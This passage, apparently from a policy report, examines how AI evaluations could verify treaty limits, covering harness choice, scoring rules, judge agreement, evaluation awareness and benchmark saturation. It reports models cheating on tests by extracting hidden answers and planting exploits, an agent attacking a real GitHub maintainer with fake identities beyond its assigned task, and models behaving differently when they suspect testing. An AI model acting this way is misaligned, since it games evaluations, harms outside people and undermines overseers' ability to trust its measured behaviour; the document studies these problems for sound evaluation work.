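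Changing the harness made a larger difference. On the same day, ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses long histories into summaries.

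OpenAI had noticed the effect of memory in July, when it investigated the low scores of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of deleting parts of it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its own products use them.

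ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the comparable one because every company's model gets the same simple interface. It also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes labelled results from both harnesses. OpenAI's launch page gives Astra's score as 99.9 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that press coverage, including TNW's own, compared that figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement on Sol's score.

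The right harness depends on the rule. If a law places extra duties on the most capable model, it seems fair to test every company's model with the same harness. For a limit on a dangerous ability, 99.9 per cent is the more relevant figure, because the states fear what a model can do after somebody has set it up well. If a treaty set a limit of 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would comply on one harness and break the limit on the other. In a newsletter on testing practice, Epoch AI similarly considers a standard harness usually good enough for comparing models, but would use leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do.

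Epoch AI also looked at how testers run GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions. Four testing libraries give the model different instructions, and their default settings for randomness range from 0 to 1. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored between 74 and 80 per cent with different instructions and settings, but Epoch AI did not find these differences statistically significant. The standard error of a score near 77 per cent on 198 questions is about 3 points, and scores varied over a similar range even when Epoch AI kept the implementation the same. The wording of the prompt may therefore have made no difference in this case.

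The harness mattered more on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software problems. Switching it changed the result by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Both benchmarks are now dated. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a replacement, and Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning it can no longer separate the best models. The 37-point gap between Astra's scores suggests that harnesses still matter a great deal on newer tests.

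Some differences between test results come from plain mistakes. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies and found that some cut answers short or returned errors, and these counted as wrong answers. One host did not receive the correct setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. MiniMax, an AI developer, reported that its model's score on the benchmark tau-bench differed by 23 points between two ways of connecting to the model. A verifier who saw only the final scores could easily mistake such faults for a lack of ability.

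### What counts as success

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol but had difficulty because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

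METR calculated the horizon under three rules. The last column applies an invented treaty limit of 40 hours to each estimate.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Keeps the limit |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Breaks the limit |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Breaks the limit |

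OpenAI would comply under only one of the three rules, and even under that rule the interval reaches the limit. If METR drops the cheating runs, the estimate is clearly over the limit, but the interval runs from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work. The parties would therefore also have to decide how sure the verifier must be of a breach. If the treaty required the whole interval to be above 40 hours, the estimate without the cheating runs would not prove one.

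The estimates differ so much because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge a model like Sol, and changing the result on several of them can move the whole fitted curve. Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The rule for treating cheating also affects rankings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that when cheating counts as failure, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

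Each rule can be defended. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, and it makes sense because the model has not done the work the task was supposed to test. But a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the work without one, so this rule may understate its ability. Dropping the cheating runs avoids guessing what the model could have done, but loses some of the most useful evidence. Counting cheating as success is odd in a test of software engineering, but it may be the best rule for a limit on hacking, because getting hold of a test's hidden files is a small example of the ability the two states fear.

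Someone must also decide which runs involved cheating before any of these rules can apply. METR acknowledges that its result depends heavily on how it detects cheating attempts. It also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that Sol would not allow full automation of AI research. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it is an expert opinion that relies partly on the prover's own data, and a rival state would have little reason to accept it.

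### What a written protocol can fix

A defender of capability limits can reply that a measure can depend on conventions without being arbitrary. Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius only at a certain air pressure, but its boiling point is not a matter of opinion. Similarly, Astra's two scores are consistent because they describe the same model under different conditions. If the parties choose the conditions in advance, a tester's preferences need not affect the result.

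A protocol for the hacking agreement could specify the exact version of the model and the harness, the budget, and the number of attempts. It could require the tester to try every effort setting and report the highest score. To reduce the risk of a weak set-up, it could list several harnesses, including the developer's own, and count the best result. The tester would repeat any run that failed for technical reasons. The protocol could also state that stealing the marked file counts as a success however the model does it. The parties might argue for months about these terms, but they would do so before anyone knew which model would be near the limit.

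There is some evidence that different testers can get consistent results. Epoch AI compared the GPQA Diamond scores in companies' release documents with its own standardised runs and reports that they match, even though everyone implements the test a little differently. Epoch AI uses one software framework for its evaluations and publishes its task definitions for five benchmarks, so outsiders can see almost exactly what it ran. ARC Prize also publishes its testing code. However, Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks that found scripts for repeating the results for only four. A treaty or a regulator could require developers of benchmarks to provide them.

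This reply answers most of the complaint about harnesses, budgets and scoring. It works less well for Sol, because METR already had a written rule that counted cheating as failure. Applying that rule gave 11.3 hours, but METR did not trust the figure as a measure of what Sol could do. Two inspectors who followed the same protocol might have agreed on 11.3 hours and both been badly wrong.

A fixed harness can also understate a model's ability. If a treaty had prescribed ARC Prize's official harness in July 2026, inspectors would have recorded 13.3 per cent for Sol on games where it scored 38.3 per cent with the settings OpenAI uses in its products. Letting the tester improve the harness would reduce this problem but restore some of the discretion the protocol was supposed to remove.

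### What a protocol cannot settle

A protocol also cannot show that the agreed test measures the ability the parties fear. ARC Prize describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as narrow and closed-ended, unlike the real world, and does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. Two governments could run the games the same way and still learn little about whether a model can shut down a power grid.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models, to check whether the benchmarks measure separate concepts. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were distinct abilities and the tests measured them properly, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. The paper also examined tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests)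 that used different scoring formats, such as multiple choice or an AI judge. A shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138.

Some tests seem to be mislabelled. In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. A protocol could make every laboratory's BBQ score exactly repeatable without making it a measure of bias.

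Reasoning and knowledge may correlate strongly because better models are better at both, so the correlation does not prove that they are the same thing. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not separate out this general ability. If most abilities rise together, even a mediocre hacking test would put most models in roughly the right order. It would be least reliable for a model trained specially to break into networks, which is probably the kind the two states would worry about most.

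The parties could check their test against something closer to the harm, for example by having several models with scores between 20 and 60 attack real networks whose owners had agreed to it. If the models above 40 usually got in and those below usually did not, the limit of 40 would have some basis. But the parties would still have to agree on which networks to attack and how much success to allow.

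Experts do not always agree on such questions even when they have no stake in the answer. Bean and colleagues had reviewers assess 46 of their papers twice, using the same list of questions about definitions, tasks and scoring. Agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers appointed by rival governments would probably agree less.

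## Why is behaviour harder to score than capability?

A program can check whether a model stole a marked file, but deception, refusal and exceeding instructions have no answer key. Somebody has to define the behaviour, set up situations where it might occur, and judge from the transcript whether it did. A capability tester can report the best result from many set-ups, but rules about behaviour usually concern how often something happens, which varies with the situation.

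### One act under two definitions

In July 2026 UK AISI set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and gave them access to the open internet. One agent, running Anthropic's model Mythos 5, stopped working on the simulated network for a while and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It also created fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the agent's behaviour as unsanctioned, but acknowledges that nobody had specifically told it to stay off the internet or to avoid social engineering (manipulating people).

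Suppose a rule forbids agents from exceeding their instructions. If this means doing something the instructions forbid, the attack on the maintainer doesn't count, because no instruction ruled it out. If it means acting against anyone who is not part of the task, the attack is a clear violation. The narrow reading gives a developer fair warning of what the rule prohibits, while the broad one covers harm that nobody thought to forbid. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) is closer to the broad reading, because it defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits it has been given.

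Whether the agent deceived anyone also depends on the definition of deception. It tried to make a real person believe something false, but many people would say that deception requires an intention to mislead somebody, and Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was dealing with were simulated "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly it held this view by replaying the incident from just before the agent submitted its code, with simulated responses instead of the real internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, yet when the researchers asked it directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person.

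Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", because the model's bad arguments all supported the conclusion that let it finish the task. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. This interpretation is plausible, but it relies on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and neither reliably shows what drives its actions. An inspector therefore has little to check if deception is defined by what the model believes.

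Anthropic has described incidents in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An inspector who looked only at the network traffic would record attacks on outside systems, while one who asked whether Claude had knowingly gone beyond its instructions might record nothing, which seems fairer.

### How well judges agree

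Even with an agreed definition, two judges may label the same transcript differently. They will also agree on some transcripts by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same number of labels at random. κ is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. In this invented example, two judges look for deception in 100 transcripts:

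| | Judge B: deceptive | Judge B: not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: deceptive | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Judge A: not deceptive | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The judges agree on 90 transcripts, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. They would agree by chance on a proportion of 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.745. This gives a κ of (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or 0.61. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial".

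κ falls when the behaviour is rare. If the judges agreed on only one deceptive transcript, and each flagged five that the other passed, they would still agree on 90 out of 100, but κ would be 0.11. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports plain percentages instead, because one label dominated its sample. But plain percentages can flatter a useless judge. If six transcripts in 100 are deceptive, a judge that never flags anything is right 94 per cent of the time.

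Judges agree best when they have something to compare an answer with. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that draw on retrieved documents, an AI judge compared each answer with a summary of the expected unsafe answer. Its agreement (κ) with two human annotators was 0.90 and 0.92 on 100 examples, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.94.

Agreement is lower when the judge has to decide whether a response is unsafe or breaks a rule. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each labelled 30 responses as violating a given rule or not. Their pooled κ was 0.71 with the AI judge and 0.76 between pairs of people. For unsafe final answers, *Chain of Risk* (2026) found an average κ of 0.68 between people and 0.74 between people and AI judges. That sample had equal numbers of each label, so κ would probably be lower in ordinary use, where unsafe answers are rarer.

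AI judges therefore seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, which makes them attractive for reading thousands of transcripts. *Intent Laundering* found that its AI judge agreed with the majority of three experts 90 per cent of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 82 per cent of the time. The comparison favours the judge because a majority vote cancels out some of the experts' individual mistakes.

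An overall agreement score can hide a label on which an automated judge and a person rarely agree. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person and an AI judge sorted 105 responses by type. The judge matched 35 of the person's 38 "compliance" labels and 18 of the 21 "refusal" labels, but only 5 of the 27 "safe help" labels. Overall agreement (κ) was 0.56. Three versions of the judge with different prompts had agreed with each other more closely, at an average of 0.75, but this didn't show that a person would accept their labels. The study had only one human rater, and other people might have sided with the judge.

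Graded qualities are also hard to score. *PsychoSafe* (2026) examined how models refuse requests from people who may be in distress. AI and human ratings agreed well on whether a response was a refusal, but less well on how psychologically sound it was on a scale of 1 to 5. The AI judge's soundness scores were on average 0.56 points higher than one annotator's and 0.94 points higher than the other's. Part of the drop in agreement comes from the agreement statistic, κ, which in its basic form treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5.

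Combining several AI judges doesn't necessarily bring scores closer to human judgement than using one. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three AI judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The judges' agreement with the human consensus, measured by κ, ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74, slightly below the best single judge, and its agreement varied by criterion from 0.34 to 0.97.

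The worst figures for agreement concern a model's reasoning. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) cites a study in which three automated classifiers read the same reasoning from twelve models and estimated how often it was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. Their estimates differed by up to 30.6 percentage points, and agreement between pairs of classifiers, measured by κ, ranged from 0.06 to 0.42. If a law required models' reasoning to be faithful 70 per cent of the time, a company could comply according to one classifier and fail according to another.

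### What judge error does to rare events

Suppose the two states in the hacking agreement add a rule that their AI agents must not attack anyone outside an assigned task. In reality 1 per cent of runs contain such an attack. An AI judge catches 90 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean runs. The measured rate is then

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585

or 5.85 per cent, nearly six times the true rate. In 10,000 runs there would be 100 violations, of which the judge would catch 90, and it would also flag 495 clean runs. Only about 15 per cent of its flags would be correct. This judge labels 95 per cent of all runs correctly, but its κ with the truth is only 0.25. If the developer cut the true rate in half, the measured rate would fall only from 5.85 to 5.43 per cent, so the verifier would barely notice.

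If the parties know the judge's error rates, they can correct the measured violation rate by subtracting the false-flag rate, then dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-flag rate. Here (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) gives the true rate of 1 per cent. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in those rates. If the judge's false-flag rate on these particular runs is 4 per cent and the parties still assume 5, the formula gives a violation rate slightly below zero.

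It is safer to have people read every flagged transcript, but in the example they would have to read 585 transcripts to confirm 90 violations, and they would never see the ten that the judge missed. After the July incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 old transcripts containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A judge with a 5 per cent false-flag rate would flag 2,000 of those transcripts even if all of them were clean, leaving people roughly 200,000 messages to read.

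### How many clean runs are enough?

A prover may also report that it found no violations. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate upper bound on the rate at 95 per cent confidence. A prover with 300 clean runs has therefore shown only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the prover needs about 30,000 clean runs.

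This is a demanding standard for long agent tasks, but a lower one might not be very useful. A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day would still have 100 violations a day at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Judge error adds to the work of testing. If the judge misses a tenth of violations, the company needs about 33,000 runs, and at a 5 per cent false-flag rate people would have to check more than 1,600 of them by hand.

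In AISI's July test, the evaluators ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. That is 8.2 per cent of runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. Even this wide interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that the runs were independent, yet later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The earlier agent had also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge.

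The 8.2 per cent figure also combines results from very different models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 combined runs, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. If AISI had tested Mythos 5 less often, the overall rate would have been lower even though no model behaved any better.

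Both 19 and 10 are defensible counts. Ten is better for calculating a rate, because each run either contains a violation or does not, and the total number of runs is known. Nineteen better reflects the extent of the misconduct, because an agent that tries to trick three people has done more wrong than one that tries to trick one. But that count depends on how reviewers divide a long sequence of events. They could record four fake accounts as four actions or as a single attempt at manipulation. AISI notes that the 19 cases were not separate incidents and came mostly from one sustained line of activity. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers the whole episode in a single entry. If a treaty allowed a state 15 violations a year, this episode would exceed the limit when counted as 19 violations, but not as 10 or one.

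### Staged tests and real use

The measured rate also depends heavily on the situation in which testers put the model. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed, and checked whether models would attack outsiders. Anthropic ran replays of its own from a particular point in the original transcript, with results that Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports. Together with the July runs, these tests give five different figures for Mythos 5:

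| Situation | What counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original challenge, open internet | Any unsanctioned action | 21% |
| 100 simulated challenges | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% |
| Anthropic's replays | Started the attack on GitHub | 83% |
| AISI's replays with 16 added facts | Continued the attack | 100% |
| The same replays with a note not to attack | Continued the attack | 12% |

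The replays start when the agent has already gone a long way towards an attack, so their high rates are not surprising. They are useful for studying causes, but they would exaggerate how often an attack occurs in a fresh run. The last two rows differ by one section of text in the agent's notes, and the rate drops from 25 runs out of 25 to 3 out of 25. A rule that sets a maximum rate of violations therefore has to specify the situation in some detail. Even then, the result may be a poor guide to behaviour in situations the testers didn't include.

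Some behaviour appears only after a model enters regular use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reviewed an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before allowing its wider use as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, partly because long tasks on a network are hard to test quickly.

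### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, or its tendency to consider that it might be. It can bias a result in either direction. A model may behave better because it suspects a safety test, or worse because it concludes that its actions in a simulation can't do real harm.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained models not to take "covert actions", which included lying, withholding information and secretly breaking rules. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that such actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent of cases for OpenAI's o3. But covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the model's reasoning, and rarer when they added such thoughts. At least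 some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model thought it was being tested. In an experimental OpenAI training run from the same research, evaluation awareness reportedly rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

More recent measurements also suggest that models are getting better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These models were asked to identify tests, and they would probably notice fewer unprompted.

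*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies how models exploit loopholes in tasks, found, however, that models very rarely mentioned being tested. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so the rate of mentions is only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

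Measures of evaluation awareness have the same weaknesses as other measures of behaviour. Li and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined true value to check them against, and found that using one fixed set of questions for every model could lower a score by up to 0.08. Studies also define evaluation awareness differently. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts a remark about being in a "sandbox" or a simulated environment as evaluation awareness, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues separate suspicion of a simulation from suspicion of an alignment test. In their simulated challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 per cent of runs, but identified one 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards what the exercise was for.

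This makes it hard to tell whether newer models are safer. In the simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute the whole decline to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the decline.

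OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent it wrote, correctly, that the responses from its tools were fabricated. One could argue that it attacked only because it knew nobody would get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the attacks still fell outside the task they had set, and that models also call real situations simulated. OpenAI found such claims in 0.76 per cent of its real internal traffic. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says the test is not real. This is sensible for a safety team looking for warning signs, but a government accused of breaking a treaty would certainly object that the model knew the test was harmless.

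### Definitions based on acts

Some rules about behaviour need almost no judgement to check. An agreement could state that an agent may contact only the computers on a permitted list. A program can compare the network log with the list, and any two inspectors with the same log will count the same number of violations. They don't have to decide what the agent believed or whether it suspected a test. AISI discovered the July incident when its security monitoring detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. Staff then read the transcripts to find out what had happened.

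More complicated conduct can also be broken down into acts, since it is easier to check whether an agent created a fake account than whether it was deceptive. Järviniemi and colleagues divided an attack on an outsider into five stages, from investigating the target to trying to deliver malicious code. They still used an AI model to classify the transcripts, and that model, Opus 5, was one of the eight being tested. The parties would have to choose the stage at which a violation begins. Claude Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 per cent of runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8 per cent. It might have gone further if it had not so often run out of room for its long reasoning.

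Definitions like these leave out the reasons for an act. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a delivery rate of zero. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly described practical obstacles. If an email account had been easier to access, for example, GPT-5.5 might have scored worse than Opus 5.5.

A host list would also penalise an agent for downloading a harmless tool from an unlisted site, while missing harm done through permitted sites. Programmers' agents often need GitHub, so a practical list would probably include it, and the attack on the maintainer would then appear in the log as a series of permitted connections. A host list is a good start if the two states want a rule they can enforce without arguing over transcripts, but they would still need judges to decide whether an agent had lied to someone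 on a permitted site.

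## Why do AI tests go out of date, and how fast?

Even if the two states agreed on a definition, a protocol and a panel of judges, their test would lose value as developers built better models. The best models may all reach similar scores, or the tasks may become too short to challenge new models. The training data may have included the questions or very similar problems. Many of the questions may turn out to have been faulty from the start. When the organisation behind a test repairs it, the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

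A verifier has to know which of these has happened, because the remedies differ. For example, keeping the questions secret helps if models have memorised the answers, but not if the questions have become too easy.

### When the best models score alike

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer reliably distinguish between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines saturation in 60 benchmarks that test language models on text. Akhtar and colleagues took most of these from the release documents of large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and added others to cover more languages and formats. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size and format, and the scores of its five best models.

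Their definition has two conditions. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be close to the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead. They measure saturation with an index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the first and fifth models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them:

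SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/n_eff]

The term n_eff is the effective number of questions. S equals 1 when the five models have the same score, and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to chance variation. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

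The index covers only the first condition, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although the top models score only about 79 per cent. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation. The 29 benchmarks therefore include at least one that models are still some way from solving.

### How an analyst's choice changes the verdict

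The index also depends heavily on n_eff. In the textbook formula for the standard error, n_eff would be the actual number of questions, n, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n by default. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the textbook formula the largest ones would have tiny standard errors and rarely look saturated.

On a benchmark with 2,500 questions, the best model might score 92 per cent and the fifth-best 90. If n_eff is the square root of the number of questions, it is 50, the standard error is 5.7 points and R is 0.35. S is then about 0.88, which counts as high saturation. If n_eff is all 2,500 questions, the same models and answers give a standard error of 0.81 points, an R of 2.47 and an S of about 0.002, which counts as very low saturation.

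One of the paper's examples changes in the same way. The top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The default index is 0.92, but using the full sample would lower it to 0.14. The paper would class that as low saturation, even though all five models answer nearly every question correctly.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. They sorted benchmarks into five categories, from very low to very high. When they switched to the full sample, only 18.3 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. When they compared the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3 per cent did. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring category, and the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both comparisons. Analysts can therefore be fairly confident that one test is more saturated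 than another, but whether a given test counts as "saturated" depends on the settings they choose.

It is reasonable to treat the sample as smaller than the number of questions. The textbook formula assumes that each question provides independent evidence, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar questions. Public rankings also mix scores from different harnesses, which adds errors that more questions would not remove. These problems justify a larger standard error, but they don't show that 2,500 questions provide only as much evidence as 50.

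### Which tests last longer?

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test questions, although they had expected secrecy to protect a benchmark. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The result is still plausible, because secrecy keeps the answers out of the training data, but models can still get better at that type of problem. Asking for written answers instead of offering multiple choice made no clear difference either.

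Larger benchmarks were less saturated. This is partly due to the formula, because the standard error shrinks as the number of questions grows. With scores of 92 and 90 per cent, S would be 0.98 on a test of 100 questions and 0.29 on one of 250,000. But more questions also help to separate models with similar scores, so using more is still good advice for test designers. Benchmarks written by experts also held up better than others of a similar age.

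Benchmarks more than five years old were only somewhat more likely to be saturated than those released in the previous two years (about 55 per cent compared with about 43 per cent). This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that also included format and other properties. The figure for young benchmarks is probably more worrying for a treaty, because a test can saturate before the treaty enters into force.

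### Contamination and training for the test

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Earlier research cited by Akhtar and colleagues estimated that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. Another study they cite found that training a model on a test set produces almost perfect scores.

Models are especially likely to have seen the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified during training, because the tasks come from 12 open-source projects whose code and release notes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, for up to 15 turns, to find out what they remembered. Each model reproduced either the original programmer's repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task after receiving only the task's ID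 number, and also gave the correct line numbers.

OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the instructions did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the point that this parameter had probably been added in a particular version of the software, so the model seems to have memorised the release notes. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen before, but it did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

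In the hacking agreement, contamination could lead to a false accusation. A model that had memorised the layout of the hundred test networks might score above the limit of 40 without being able to break into any other network.

Developers can also train a model for a test without having its questions, by using similar problems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes gains in programming and mathematics to this method. It works well in those fields because a program can check the solutions. Tests that a program can score are therefore the easiest to train for, and they are also the ones hostile parties can most easily agree on.

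This kind of practice, unlike memorising answers, can give a model a real skill, though perhaps a narrow one. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that repeated optimisation against fixed tests brings the top scores closer together, but they acknowledge that they cannot identify the cause from their data.

### Faults that come to light late

Some tests are faulty from the start, but nobody notices until models get good at them. When every model fails a question, it is hard to tell whether the question is difficult or impossible. Once models solve most of the other questions, people look more closely at the ones that remain.

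This is roughly what happened with SWE-bench Verified. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slowdown. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks.

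Most of the faulty tasks had tests that were too strict. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the instructions, so a correct repair with a differently named function would fail. Other tests checked for features that were not part of the task. OpenAI had tried to remove such problems when it created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

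OpenAI found faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16 per cent. If no model could solve those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models scored 81. Much of the apparent slowdown in AI progress may therefore have come from the test. The 84 per cent ceiling is rough, because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks and some of the faulty ones may be solvable with a lucky guess.

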